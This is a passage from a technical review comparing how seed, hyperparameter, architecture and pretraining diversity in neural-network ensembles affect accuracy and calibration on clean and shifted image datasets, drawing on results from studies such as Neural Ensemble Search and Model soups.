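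A weakness of the comparison with seed ensembles is that the members of the row and the hyper-deep ensemble could be selected from a large pool by validation score, while the seed ensemble consisted of whatever models its few seeds produced. Some of the gain may therefore come from selection rather than from varying the hyperparameters. A fairer baseline would be an ensemble selected greedily from many seeds trained at the best setting.

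For larger networks, Wenzel and colleagues ran 100 trials of random search over six weight penalties and the amount of label smoothing, a technique explained below. The results for ResNet-20, with four members per ensemble, were:

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Normalised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, single network | 68.2% | 1.178 | 0.064 | – |
| CIFAR-100, seed ensemble | 72.6% | 0.971 | 0.059 | 1.177 |
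| CIFAR-100, hyper-deep ensemble | 74.2% | 0.925 | 0.049 | 1.323 |
| CIFAR-10, single network | 92.7% | 0.262 | 0.035 | – |
| CIFAR-10, seed ensemble | 93.7% | 0.193 | 0.010 | 1.393 |
| CIFAR-10, hyper-deep ensemble | 94.0% | 0.192 | 0.012 | 1.451 |

On CIFAR-100, the seed ensemble is 4.4 points more accurate than a single network, and the hyper-deep ensemble adds another 1.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the hyper-deep ensemble is only 0.3 points more accurate than the seed ensemble, its NLL is nearly the same, and its ECE is slightly worse.

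The benefit was also smaller for a stronger network. With Wide ResNet-28-10, a much larger model, replacing a seed ensemble with a hyper-deep ensemble lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 by 0.009, from 0.661 to 0.652, compared with a drop of 0.046 for ResNet-20. Of these two residual networks, the one with more errors left to fix gained more, but the perceptron got over 70% of CIFAR-100 wrong and gained almost nothing.

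### Results on corrupted images

Wenzel and colleagues also tested their ensembles on CIFAR-10-C. Every kind of ensemble beat the single network, and the ensembles had similar mean accuracies. Their appendix plots NLL and ECE at different levels of corruption, but they don't claim there that hyper-deep ensembles do better than seed ensembles.

This is only weak evidence that varied settings don't help under shift. They had barely helped on clean CIFAR-10 images, so there was little gain to carry over to corrupted ones. CIFAR-100 would have been a better test because the gain on clean images was about five times as large, but the corruption experiment did not include it.

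Another test measured how well low confidence identified images from classes the networks had never seen. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the hyper-deep ensemble was slightly better than the seed ensemble at flagging CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, but slightly worse at flagging photographs of house numbers.

### Settings that change features and settings that change confidence

Whether varying the hyperparameters helps probably depends on which ones vary. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. This makes the network more confident but doesn't change the class it predicts for any image.

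Some hyperparameters mainly change how confident the network is. With ten classes, for example, label smoothing might lower the training target for the true class from 1 to 0.91 and raise the target for each other class from 0 to 0.01. Its most direct effect is to make the network less confident. A weight penalty on the last layer has a similar effect, because smaller weights produce smaller scores.

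Other settings can change which features the network learns. Dropout and weight penalties in earlier layers affect the features, and the learning rate affects which solution training reaches. Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, is probably the most relevant to shift because it trains the network to ignore certain changes. If one member is trained with random brightness changes and another with random blurring, they may well fail on different corruptions. The division isn't clean, since label smoothing can also affect the features to some extent.

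Differences in confidence alone can create a Jensen gap. If the true class is the second class, the two versions of the network above give it probabilities of 0.245 and 0.117, for an average loss of 1.775. Their averaged prediction gives it 0.181, for a loss of 1.709. The gap is 0.066, although the two members make exactly the same mistakes.

Disagreement between predicted classes separates the two effects, because rescaling cannot change it. By this measure, varying the hyperparameters in Wenzel and colleagues' experiments did more than alter confidence. Varying them as well as the seed raised normalised disagreement from 1.177 to 1.323 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.688 to 0.896 for three LeNets. Adding members also increased disagreement more when the hyperparameters varied. On Fashion-MNIST, going from three perceptrons to five raised the disagreement of the hyper-deep ensemble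 from 0.59 to 0.70, while that of the seed ensemble stayed at about 0.46.

The distinction matters under shift because a level of confidence that suits clean images may be far too high for corrupted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with models pretrained on satellite images. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, chosen on clean data. On images with heavy cloud, it left one model's ECE essentially unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped somewhat but were still badly calibrated. A member whose label smoothing looks ideal on clean validation images is likely to be badly calibrated on corrupted ones too.

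Another reason for caution about the CIFAR-10-C result is that Wenzel and colleagues varied only weight penalties and label smoothing in their experiments with residual networks. They kept the settings most likely to change how a network responds to fog or noise, such as augmentation, the same for every ensemble member.

### Fine-tuned models on shifted photographs

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, varied a much wider range of settings. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, with randomly chosen learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and augmentation each time. They tested the models on five shifted datasets, including Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, sketches, and photographs of objects in unusual positions. Their ensembles average the models' scores instead of their probabilities.

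| | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the shifted datasets. So even with a shared backbone, the choice of settings can make a large difference under shift and little difference on ordinary images. Averaging all the models gained three points over the best one on the shifted datasets. But Wortsman and colleagues did not compare this with an ensemble of 72 seeds, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the settings.

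Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger models, and the gain appeared in only one of them. With 58 versions of the first model, a greedy ensemble scored 84.3% on the shifted datasets, compared with 84.4% for the single version that did best on validation data. With 20 versions of the second, the ensemble scored 86.2% and the best single version 85.6%.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) directly compared varying the hyperparameters with varying the seed in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and trained only its last two layers. One test set was ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. A single model classified 37.9% of them correctly. With five members, the seed ensemble and the ensemble with varied hyperparameters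 both reached 39.9%. With 50 members, the seed ensemble scored 38.8% and the varied one 42.5%.

Varied settings thus helped on this dataset, but only in an ensemble ten times the usual size. One reason may be that five members hardly differed, whether the seed or the settings varied. Rubinstein and colleagues counted the different classes that the five members predicted for each mildly corrupted image. The average was 1.09 for seeds and 1.11 for varied settings, where 1 means complete agreement. Another of their measures, which also reflects differences in probability, rose more, from 1.11 to 1.23. The settings seem to have changed the members' confidence more than their choice of class.

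Differences in confidence can still help detect unusual images. Rubinstein and colleagues used the confidence of the averaged prediction to separate severely corrupted images from clean ones. Their score is how often a random corrupted image gets a less confident prediction than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Varying the hyperparameters raised the score from 0.835 to 0.861.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) confirms that ensembles are better calibrated under shift than their individual members, both for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned ones. Its ensembles were random sets of three models from a pool of trained classifiers. It didn't compare these with ensembles whose members differ only in seed, so it doesn't show whether varying the hyperparameters adds anything.

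### A poor result in regression, and a fairer control

In regression, a network outputs a number and an estimate of its uncertainty. Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDEUQ*, ranked six methods by NLL on ten regression datasets (1 is best). Hyperparameter ensembles had a mean rank of 4.7, well behind seed ensembles at 2.5. AutoDEUQ, which searches over architectures and hyperparameters jointly and then applies greedy selection, came first at 1.5.

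The hyperparameter ensembles beat the seed ensembles on only three datasets, the three smallest. On one of the others, their NLL was 21.1, compared with 2.8 for seeds, although their typical prediction error was only slightly larger. This suggests they were badly overconfident. Egele and colleagues blame the hyperparameter ensembles' simple architecture. They ran those ensembles themselves but copied the seed ensembles' scores from an earlier paper, so the two kinds of ensemble may differ in more than their source of diversity.

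Egele and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that gives seeds the same chance of selection as settings. They trained networks on noisy sine-wave data from two separate intervals and tested them between and beyond those intervals. Greedy selection then picked five networks from each of several pools of 500. The networks differed only in their initial weights in one pool, only in their hyperparameters in another, and in both architecture and hyperparameters in a third.

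The ensemble chosen from 500 seeds of a single hyperparameter setting gave poor estimates of its own uncertainty away from the training data. Egele and colleagues think the task was so simple that the same setting produced much the same network every time. Varying the hyperparameters alone still gave too little uncertainty in the gap between the two intervals, and varying both worked best on this task. None of these studies ran the same control with image classifiers.

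## Do ensembles of different architectures hold up better under shift?

Ensembles of different architectures hold up better on corrupted images than ensembles of one architecture, at least in the main experiment, Neural Ensemble Search, where Zaidi and colleagues used an algorithm to choose a separate architecture for each member. Part of this advantage comes from using other corrupted images to choose the members. There are fewer tests on natural shifts, and in those, mixing architectures has not reliably beaten training one good architecture with several seeds.

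### How Neural Ensemble Search works

Architecture search looks for good network designs automatically. To keep this manageable, it usually designs only a cell, a small block of operations that the network repeats several times. The search space that Zaidi and colleagues used most comes from DARTS, an earlier search method, and contains about 10¹⁸ designs. Each design specifies how the parts of the cell connect and which of seven operations, such as a small convolution or a pooling step, each connection applies.

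Zaidi and colleagues look for M designs at once. Write f(α, θ) for a network with architecture α and weights θ. The objective is to choose α₁, …, α_M so as to minimise

validation loss of [f(α₁, θ₁) + … + f(α_M, θ_M)] / M

where the weights θᵢ come from training architecture αᵢ on its own. The networks train separately because earlier work found that training all members through one shared loss tends to give worse ensembles, especially with large networks.

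Nobody can try every combination, so Zaidi and colleagues first train a pool of K networks and then pick M of them. They use the greedy selection described in the previous section, except that no network can enter twice. The simplest way to build the pool is random search: draw K designs at random and train each one. The alternative is a form of evolution:

1. Train 50 random designs, which make up the first population.
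2. Use greedy selection to find ten networks in the population that work well together, and pick one of the ten at random as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design with one random change, such as a pooling step in place of a convolution.
4. Train the new design, add it to the population and drop the oldest network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K networks exist. The pool includes all of them, even those that have left the population.

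Ordinary evolutionary search takes the best network in a random sample as the parent, so it can end up with many versions of one good design. Taking the parent from an ensemble makes complementary designs more likely to become parents. Each step is small, though. When Zaidi and colleagues made 20 variants of each of five designs, each with a single change, the variants made much the same predictions as their parents.

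For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each pool had K = 400 networks. The networks were small and took about 40 minutes each to train, so a pool took about 267 GPU hours.

### Diversity and the strength of the members

Changing the architecture seems to alter predictions more than changing the seed. Zaidi and colleagues trained five random architectures from 20 seeds each and projected the 100 sets of predictions onto a plane, where they clustered by architecture. Normalised disagreement was 0.946 in a 30-member ensemble with varied architectures and 0.767 in a seed ensemble of the same size.

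The next table gives results for ten-member ensembles on clean images. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The "DARTS design" is the architecture that the DARTS method found.

| | Normalised disagreement | Oracle NLL | Average member's NLL | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seeds of the best design in a random search | 0.823 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 10.8% |
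| CIFAR-10, seeds of the DARTS design | 0.932 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, evolved designs | 0.943 | 0.088 | 0.493 | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, seeds of the best design in a random search | 0.742 | 0.956 | 1.743 | 37.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, seeds of the DARTS design | 0.749 | 1.009 | 1.813 | 39.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, evolved designs | 0.768 | 0.910 | 1.728 | 37.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved ensemble beats the ensemble of random-search seeds by 1.4 points, even though its members are worse on average. The two seed ensembles also differ a lot from each other. Seeds of the DARTS design disagree almost as much as the evolved designs do, so some architectures give diverse ensembles without being mixed with others. On Tiny ImageNet, the evolved members had both the lowest average loss and the most diversity, so there was no trade-off between the two.

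A sharper test of ensembles with weaker members uses NAS-Bench-201, a search space of only 15,625 designs. Its creators trained every design from three seeds, so Zaidi and colleagues could look up the best one. On a version of ImageNet with tiny images and 120 classes, an ensemble of three seeds of the best design had an error of 49.9%, compared with 47.9% for an ensemble of three evolved designs, even though the average evolved member was clearly weaker. On clean CIFAR-10, the ensemble of seeds did better, with an error of 7.2% compared with 7.6% for the evolved designs.

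An ensemble of different architectures can be less accurate than a single network if its members are not selected. In *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search*, Hamid, Wan and colleagues (2023) ensembled three randomly chosen architectures from a search space with a shared cell structure. The ensemble reached 39.7% accuracy on a small version of ImageNet, compared with 45.9% for the best single network. An ensemble of three architectures from a pool produced by evolutionary search reached 52.0%.

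### Errors on corrupted images

Zaidi and colleagues also compared seeds, hyperparameters and architectures, with ten members per ensemble. In the table below, the first ensemble consists of DARTS networks trained from different seeds. The second keeps the DARTS architecture but varies the learning rate and weight decay. The third keeps the DARTS cell but varies the number of cells and the network's width. The last two vary the cell itself. They chose the members of every ensemble except the first from a pool by greedy selection.

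| Classification error | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Varied learning rate and weight decay | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Varied depth and width | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
| Random architectures | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Evolved architectures | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

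On clean images, all five ensembles are within a point of one another, and the one with varied settings does best on CIFAR-100. At severity 5, the ensemble of evolved architectures leads the seed ensemble by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on CIFAR-100. Its lead also grows relative to the number of errors. On CIFAR-10, it makes 6% fewer errors than the seed ensemble on clean images and 19% fewer at severity 5.

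Changing the depth and width helped little, although this also changes the architecture. A deeper or wider stack of the same cells probably responds to blur or noise much as the original does.

These figures have no error bars, and the size of the lead depends on the training settings. Zaidi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each dataset in this comparison, but used default values in their main experiments. In those experiments, on CIFAR-10 at severity 5, ensembles of DARTS networks trained from different seeds had an error of 42.9% and ensembles of evolved architectures had an error of 37.4%, a lead of 5.5 points.

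### Members chosen with corrupted images

The ensembles in the table were built with different information about corruption, so the comparison doesn't establish that varied architectures make an ensemble robust. Zaidi and colleagues held back four kinds of corruption for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation) and tested on 15 others. Greedy selection used validation images with the four corruptions, at the same severity as the test images. Evolution switched at random between clean and corrupted validation images when selecting parents. The DARTS design, however, was not chosen with corruption in mind.

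The test corruptions are new to the ensembles, but some resemble familiar ones. Gaussian noise and shot noise resemble speckle noise, and defocus blur resembles Gaussian blur. The evolved ensembles also benefit from being selected separately for each severity, so the one with 7.7% error on clean images is a different selection from the one with 34.9% error at severity 5. The plain seed ensemble is the same at every severity. Someone who deploys one ensemble without knowing how corrupted the images will be cannot match the selection to the severity.

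Access to corrupted validation images isn't the whole explanation, because the ensembles with varied settings and those with varied depth and width also had it, yet gained only 2.5 and 1.2 points respectively on CIFAR-10. Selection can only pick robust networks if the pool contains some, and every network in those two pools used the DARTS cell.

Some cell designs can be much more robust than others. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested the 6,466 distinct designs among the 15,625 in NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-10-C. All were trained the same way, with only random flips and crops as augmentation, yet their accuracy on corrupted images varied widely. For most corruptions, the gap between the best design and the average one grew with severity.

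The architecture ensembles may do better because their members complement one another, or because selection found individual designs that are more robust to corruption. In the second case, an ensemble of one such design trained from several seeds might do just as well.

### How much comes from choosing one robust design?

Zaidi and colleagues ran a baseline that helps to separate the two, a seed ensemble of the single design with the lowest loss on corrupted validation images. The first column of errors below is for seeds of a design that was not chosen for its performance under shift. This is the best design on clean validation images in NAS-Bench-201, and the DARTS design in the DARTS space.

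| | Severity | Seeds, design not chosen for shift | Seeds, design chosen on corrupted images | Evolved designs, selected on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 27.1% | 28.3% | 22.5% |
| | 5 | 46.3% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 54.5% | 57.0% | 46.7% |
| | 5 | 69.9% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| DARTS space, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| | 5 | 42.9% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
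| DARTS space, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 55.1% | 54.8% | 49.1% |
| | 5 | 68.5% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| DARTS space, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | 54.6% | 53.8% | 52.7% |
| | 5 | 71.6% | 70.5% | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at corruption severity 5 in NAS-Bench-201, the evolved ensemble of different architectures scores 13.3 points better than an ensemble that varies only the seed of the architecture that does best on clean images. Choosing that single architecture on corrupted images instead, and still varying only the seed, gains 9.2 of those points. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing architectures therefore comes from avoiding an architecture that does badly under severe corruption.

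At severity 3, the same baseline, which uses the design chosen on corrupted images, does slightly worse than the design that does best on clean images, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The evolved ensembles do much better than either. At severity 5 in the DARTS space, choosing one robust design accounts for about a third of the evolved ensembles' lead on CIFAR-10 and over half on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet at severity 5, the evolved ensemble is only 0.3 points ahead of an ensemble of the robust design trained from different seeds, which is within the error bars.

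The evolved ensembles do better than the second column in every row, so mixing designs probably has some benefit beyond that of choosing one robust design. Jung and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When they ranked designs by accuracy on each kind of corruption, the rankings were mostly uncorrelated. A design that copes well with noise may be poor at fog, so how well a single design does depends heavily on which corruptions turn up, and a mixture reduces that dependence. This could also explain why a single design chosen on four corruptions did badly at severity 3 on the other 15.

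### Selecting among seeds, and evolving on clean images

The evolved ensembles also benefited from greedy selection from a large pool, as the hyper-deep ensembles in the previous section did. To check whether this explains their lead, Zaidi and colleagues trained many seeds of one architecture on Tiny ImageNet and selected greedily from those.

Selection improved the seed ensembles, but when each method could train 400 networks, both random search and evolution over architectures still had a lower loss than the best of these seed ensembles. Evolution did so even with only 200 networks. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet both searches also did better than the seed ensembles at severity 5.

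That lead must be small when the searches train only 200 networks. With that budget, random architectures have an error of 69.9% at severity 5, compared with 70.5% for seeds of the robust design without selection, and selection would narrow the difference further. Tiny ImageNet was also the dataset where varied architectures helped least under shift. The same control would be more informative at severity 5 in NAS-Bench-201, where the gap is over four points, but that benchmark has only three trained networks per design, which leaves nothing to select from.

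Selecting ensemble members from networks that differ only in seed may also help little on corrupted images. Zaidi and colleagues found that a network's loss on CIFAR-10-C depended much less on its seed than on its architecture. If all the networks with the same architecture are about equally bad at severe blur, no selection rule can build a blur-resistant ensemble from them.

Another ablation removed corrupted images from evolution. Greedy selection used only clean validation images to choose parents, and corrupted ones only to pick the final ensemble. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, the resulting ensembles did worse than those from the usual evolved pool and even those from random search. Evolving towards ensembles that do well on clean images had apparently left fewer designs that cope with corruption. These ensembles still consistently beat all the seed ensembles, but because corrupted images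 guided the final selection, this doesn't show that varied architectures help someone who has only clean images.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would give both kinds of ensemble the same validation images, the same number of trained networks, the same selection rule and the same number of members. It would choose the seed ensemble's architecture by how well several seeds of it do together, since the best single network need not give the best ensemble. And it would run the whole comparison twice, once with clean validation images and once with corrupted ones. For CIFAR-10 at severity 5 in NAS-Bench-201, the figures from Zaidi and colleagues fill three of the four cells, though without selection among seeds:

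| Error | Members differ in seed | Members differ in architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on clean images | 46.3% | – |
| Chosen on corrupted images | 37.1% | 33.0% |

The missing result is the error of varied architectures chosen on clean images, and it matters most to anyone who cannot foresee the shift. An error near 46% would mean that the robustness of varied architectures comes from choosing them on corrupted validation images. If the error were near 33%, mixing architectures would be useful protection against unanticipated shifts.

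The test should also split each ensemble's loss on shifted images into the average member's loss and the Jensen gap. A lower average loss would mean that the search had found more robust networks, in which case an ensemble of the most robust architecture, trained from different seeds, might do as well. A larger gap would mean that mixing architectures helps. Zaidi and colleagues report that seed ensembles tended to be less diverse at every severity, which is some evidence that mixing helps, but their diversity measures do not give the split directly.

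Some people will have corrupted images to use for selection. Greedy selection needs few of them, because it only decides which networks go into the ensemble. With a tenth of the validation images, Zaidi and colleagues got almost the same test loss as with the full set, on both clean and corrupted images. A hospital that expects scans from a new machine could perhaps label a few dozen of them, but it could not select for a machine it doesn't know about.

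### Later searches

Hamid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to have validation images from the shifted distribution, so they selected ensemble members using clean images and tested on corrupted ones. They compared the evolutionary method with their own, which uses a statistical model of the search space to choose which designs to evaluate and weights the selected members unequally. On CIFAR-10 at severity 5, ten-member ensembles from the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, 55.5% and 55.6%. Their method's NLL was 8% lower, and its ECE was 0.254, compared with 0.279 for the evolutionary method.

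This is the right validation set for the empty cell, but the corruption test had no seed ensemble for comparison. The members were also unusually closely related, because Hamid and colleagues used a search space in which one large network is trained once and each smaller design is a slice of it with the same weights. Such designs probably make most of the same mistakes. With the evolutionary method, going from three members to ten raised accuracy at severity 5 by only 0.05 points.

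Stronger training may shrink the benefit of varied architectures. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling*, trained designs from the DARTS space to much lower error rates than Zaidi and colleagues had. They compared three-member ensembles on clean images:

| | CIFAR-10, average member's error | CIFAR-10, disagreement | CIFAR-10, ensemble error | CIFAR-100, ensemble error |
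|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds of the DARTS design | 2.69% | 2.08% | 2.42% | 14.56% |
| Random search, then greedy selection | 2.87% | 2.29% | 2.50% | 15.24% |
| Shu and colleagues' search | 2.78% | 2.27% | 2.36% | 14.55% |

Members with different architectures again disagree more and are individually weaker, but here the two effects roughly cancel. The random search was at a disadvantage because its pool had 50 networks instead of 400. Zaidi and colleagues also tested larger networks and found that varying the architecture worked as well as or better than varying the seed, though they caution that they need more runs to be sure.

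Shu and colleagues tested adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to fool a particular network, but not corrupted images. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen member, and the whole ensemble then classified the altered image. Under the strongest set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble of DARTS seeds reached 49.7% accuracy and the ensemble of searched architectures reached 57.2%, a difference of 7.5 points. The attacked members differed by about as much, scoring 30.0% and 37.6%. The searched ensemble may therefore be more robust simply because each of its members is harder to fool, the same ambiguity as with corrupted images.

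Much other work tries to reduce the computation the search needs. *One-Shot Neural Ensemble Architecture Search by Diversity-Guided Search Space Shrinking* (2021) trains one large network that contains all the candidate designs and discards parts of the search space during training. Shu and colleagues also estimate each design's quality from a shared network. Zaidi and colleagues had tried this shortcut and got worse ensembles, probably because a design's performance with shared weights poorly predicts its performance after separate training.

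Researchers still search for varied architectures. *SQUAD* (2026) builds ensembles of networks that can stop computing early, drawing on the method of Shu and colleagues. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) instead searches for one architecture to predict clicks on online content, and assumes that the ensemble's members will differ only in seed and data order. Under that assumption, the search can estimate, without training all the members of a new ensemble, whether it would be better.

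### Convolutional networks and transformers on natural shifts

All the designs in these search spaces are convolutional networks. A vision transformer processes images quite differently, so pairing a convolutional network with a transformer might work better than pairing it with another convolutional network. This seems to be true on ordinary test images. *Exploring Synergistic Ensemble Learning* (2025) compares mixtures of several network types on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and combining convolutional networks with transformers improves accuracy the most.

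Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, tested such pairs on natural shifts. They combined a large network with a much smaller one, for example a vision transformer with a ResNet-34. The pair's class scores are a weighted sum:

pair's scores = w₁ × large network's scores + w₂ × small network's scores

Zhou and colleagues chose the two weights to minimise NLL on the validation data they also used for tuning, so they needed no data with the test shift. The shifted test sets were Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs and pictures of animals from wildlife cameras that had supplied no training images.

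A large network paired with a small one consistently classified images better than the large network alone, once the small one used at least a tenth of the large one's compute. The pair's confidence also better separated right answers from wrong ones. How the two networks were weighted mattered a great deal, since with equal weights and a very small partner, the pair did significantly worse than the large network alone. ECE hardly improved, but Zhou and colleagues had already calibrated each network with temperature scaling.

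This shows that a weaker network of another type can help on natural shifts. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the architecture, because the two networks could also differ in size and pretraining, and the pair was compared only with the large network by itself. A comparison with two seeds of the large network would have been more informative, although it would have doubled the compute.

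*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) compares mixed-architecture ensembles with seed ensembles on plankton photographs, using test images with a natural shift. Each seed ensemble has three networks of one architecture, and each mixed ensemble has four networks of different architectures. Mixing convolutional networks generally gave a big improvement over convolutional seed ensembles, but mixing transformers did not beat the transformer seed ensembles. The best ensembles were seed ensembles, one of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, and one of BEiT, a transformer.

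The plankton study includes no mixtures of convolutional networks and transformers, because the two types differ greatly in confidence. The more confident type would tend to dominate an equal average, though learned weights like those of Zhou and colleagues can reduce this problem. The study also found that no single architecture was best on all the shifted test sets. Someone who picks one architecture in advance may therefore pick badly. A mixture of convolutional networks limits the loss from a bad choice, even if it performs worse than the seed ensemble that turns out to be best.

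## What is gained by combining models with different pretraining?

On ordinary ImageNet images, combining models with very different pretraining helps more than varying the seed, the hyperparameters or the architecture. Combining pretrained backbones also helps under natural distribution shifts, but much of that improvement can come from including one backbone that is already robust. On some datasets, that backbone alone does almost as well as the ensemble.

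### Pairs of similar accuracy

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired a ResNet-50 with one other model at a time and averaged the two models' scores. In their main analysis, they used only models with an ImageNet accuracy of 74–78%, so that a pair could not do better simply because its second model was much stronger. They also adjusted each model's confidence before averaging (see the next section).

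Their measure of difference is error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. Averaging their results for individual models gives these figures:

| How the second model differs from ResNet-50 | Number of models | Second model's accuracy | Error inconsistency | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 75.4% | 9.5% | 77.1% |
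| Architecture | 17 | 76.5% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| Training objective | 2 | 75.1% | 12.6% | 78.1% |
| Dataset | 4 | 76.4% | 18.4% | 81.7% |

Error inconsistency rises at every step, but the evidence for the step from architecture to training objective comes from only two models, and their pairs were slightly less accurate than the average pair of architectures. Varying the hyperparameters made errors a little less alike than varying the seed did, but the pairs were no more accurate because most of the changed settings made the second model worse.

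The four models in the last row are quite different from one another:

| Second model | How it learned to classify ImageNet | Accuracy | Error inconsistency | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Trained on labels from a larger version of ImageNet | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S | Linear classifier fitted to ImageNet labels | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L | Zero-shot | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.2% |
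| ALIGN | Zero-shot | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

ALIGN and CLIP both learned to match images with text. As zero-shot classifiers, they compare an image with a short text for each class and pick the closest text, so they need no ImageNet labels. Their mistakes differ most from those of ResNet-50. The vision transformer trained on more labelled data of the same kind differs from ResNet-50 about as much as an ordinary change of architecture would, so new pretraining data don't guarantee different mistakes.

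### Why some pairs gain so much more

The gain depends on how many images are in dispute and how often the pair settles them correctly. Let d be the error inconsistency and c the share of those images that the average gets right. Leaving aside the rare images on which averaging two wrong predictions gives the right answer,

pair's accuracy = members' mean accuracy + (c − ½) × d

If the average were right on only half of the images that exactly one model classifies correctly, it would be no more accurate than the mean of the two models. For two seeds of ResNet-50, these images make up 8.5% of the total and the average is right on about 63% of them, which gives a gain of 1.1 points. The gain for ResNet-50 and ALIGN is 7.6 points because both figures are higher, at 23.0% and about 83%.

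When two models disagree, the average of their predictions tends to follow the more confident one, as explained in the first section. This helps only if models tend to be more confident when they are right and the other model is wrong.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that this tendency grows as training methods diverge. When two models differed only in seed, neither was noticeably more confident than the other on the images it alone got right. When ResNet-50 and CLIP-S disagreed and one was right, that model was often much more confident. CLIP-S specialised in classes of human-made things and ResNet-50 in classes from nature. Models with different architectures also specialised, but not in particular classes.

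Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's specialisation comes from its separately collected training data. They also compared CLIP-S with SimCLR, which has a similar training objective but was trained on ImageNet images. These two models again specialised by nature versus human-made classes, which is consistent with the data playing a large role, although the models also differ in architecture. Weighting ResNet-50 and CLIP-S differently on nature and human-made classes raised the pair's accuracy only from 80.42% to 80.45%, presumably because the models' confidence already reflected most of their specialisation.

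The models also differ in the features they compute before the final layer. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the features of ResNet-50 with those of a second model, ranked them by how little they overlapped, and trained a linear classifier on the highest-ranked ones. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed an average of 2,304 features when the second model differed only in its random seed, 1,392 when it had a different architecture, and 512 when it was trained on a different dataset.

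### How a much weaker model can help

The same formula shows when a weak partner is worth having. If the stronger model has accuracy a and the weaker one b, the pair beats the stronger model when

c > ½ + (a − b) / 2d

A zero-shot version of CLIP-S scores 63.3% on ImageNet, 13 points below ResNet-50. But exactly one of the two models is right on 26.8% of images (their error inconsistency), and CLIP-S is right where ResNet-50 is wrong on about 6.9%. To beat ResNet-50, the average of their predictions must be right on more than about 74% of the images where only one model is right. It is right on about 81% of them, and the pair reaches 78.0%. ResNet-50 gains less when averaged with a second copy of itself trained from another seed, although that copy is far more accurate than CLIP-S.

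In a larger test, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started from BiT-1k, a network with 82.9% accuracy, and greedily added models that each scored below 78%. The ensemble reached 86.7%. The best first model to add was always one trained with a different objective, on different data, or both.

However, adding a much weaker model can reduce accuracy. Averaging MPL with ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from MPL's 90.2% to 89.0%. ResNet-50 is right where MPL is wrong on only about 1.7% of images, so to match MPL alone, the average would need to be right on 90% of the images that only one of the two models classifies correctly. It is right on about 83%. ResNet-50 also made the two largest vision transformers in the study slightly worse. These pairs give both models equal weight. Giving the weaker model less weight could avoid the loss, as it did for the unequal pairs of Zhou and colleagues in the previous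 section.

### Different mistakes or more information?

All these figures come from ImageNet's ordinary validation images, so they show what different pretraining can add in-distribution but not how the same pairs would perform on shifted data.

They also mix diversity with new information. Matching the models' accuracies does not match the data behind them, and ALIGN and CLIP bring a great deal of training data that ResNet-50 never saw. Conversely, ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels, which the zero-shot models did not use. A comparison between two versions of CLIP-L suggests that these labels account for much of the gain:

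| | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 76.6% |
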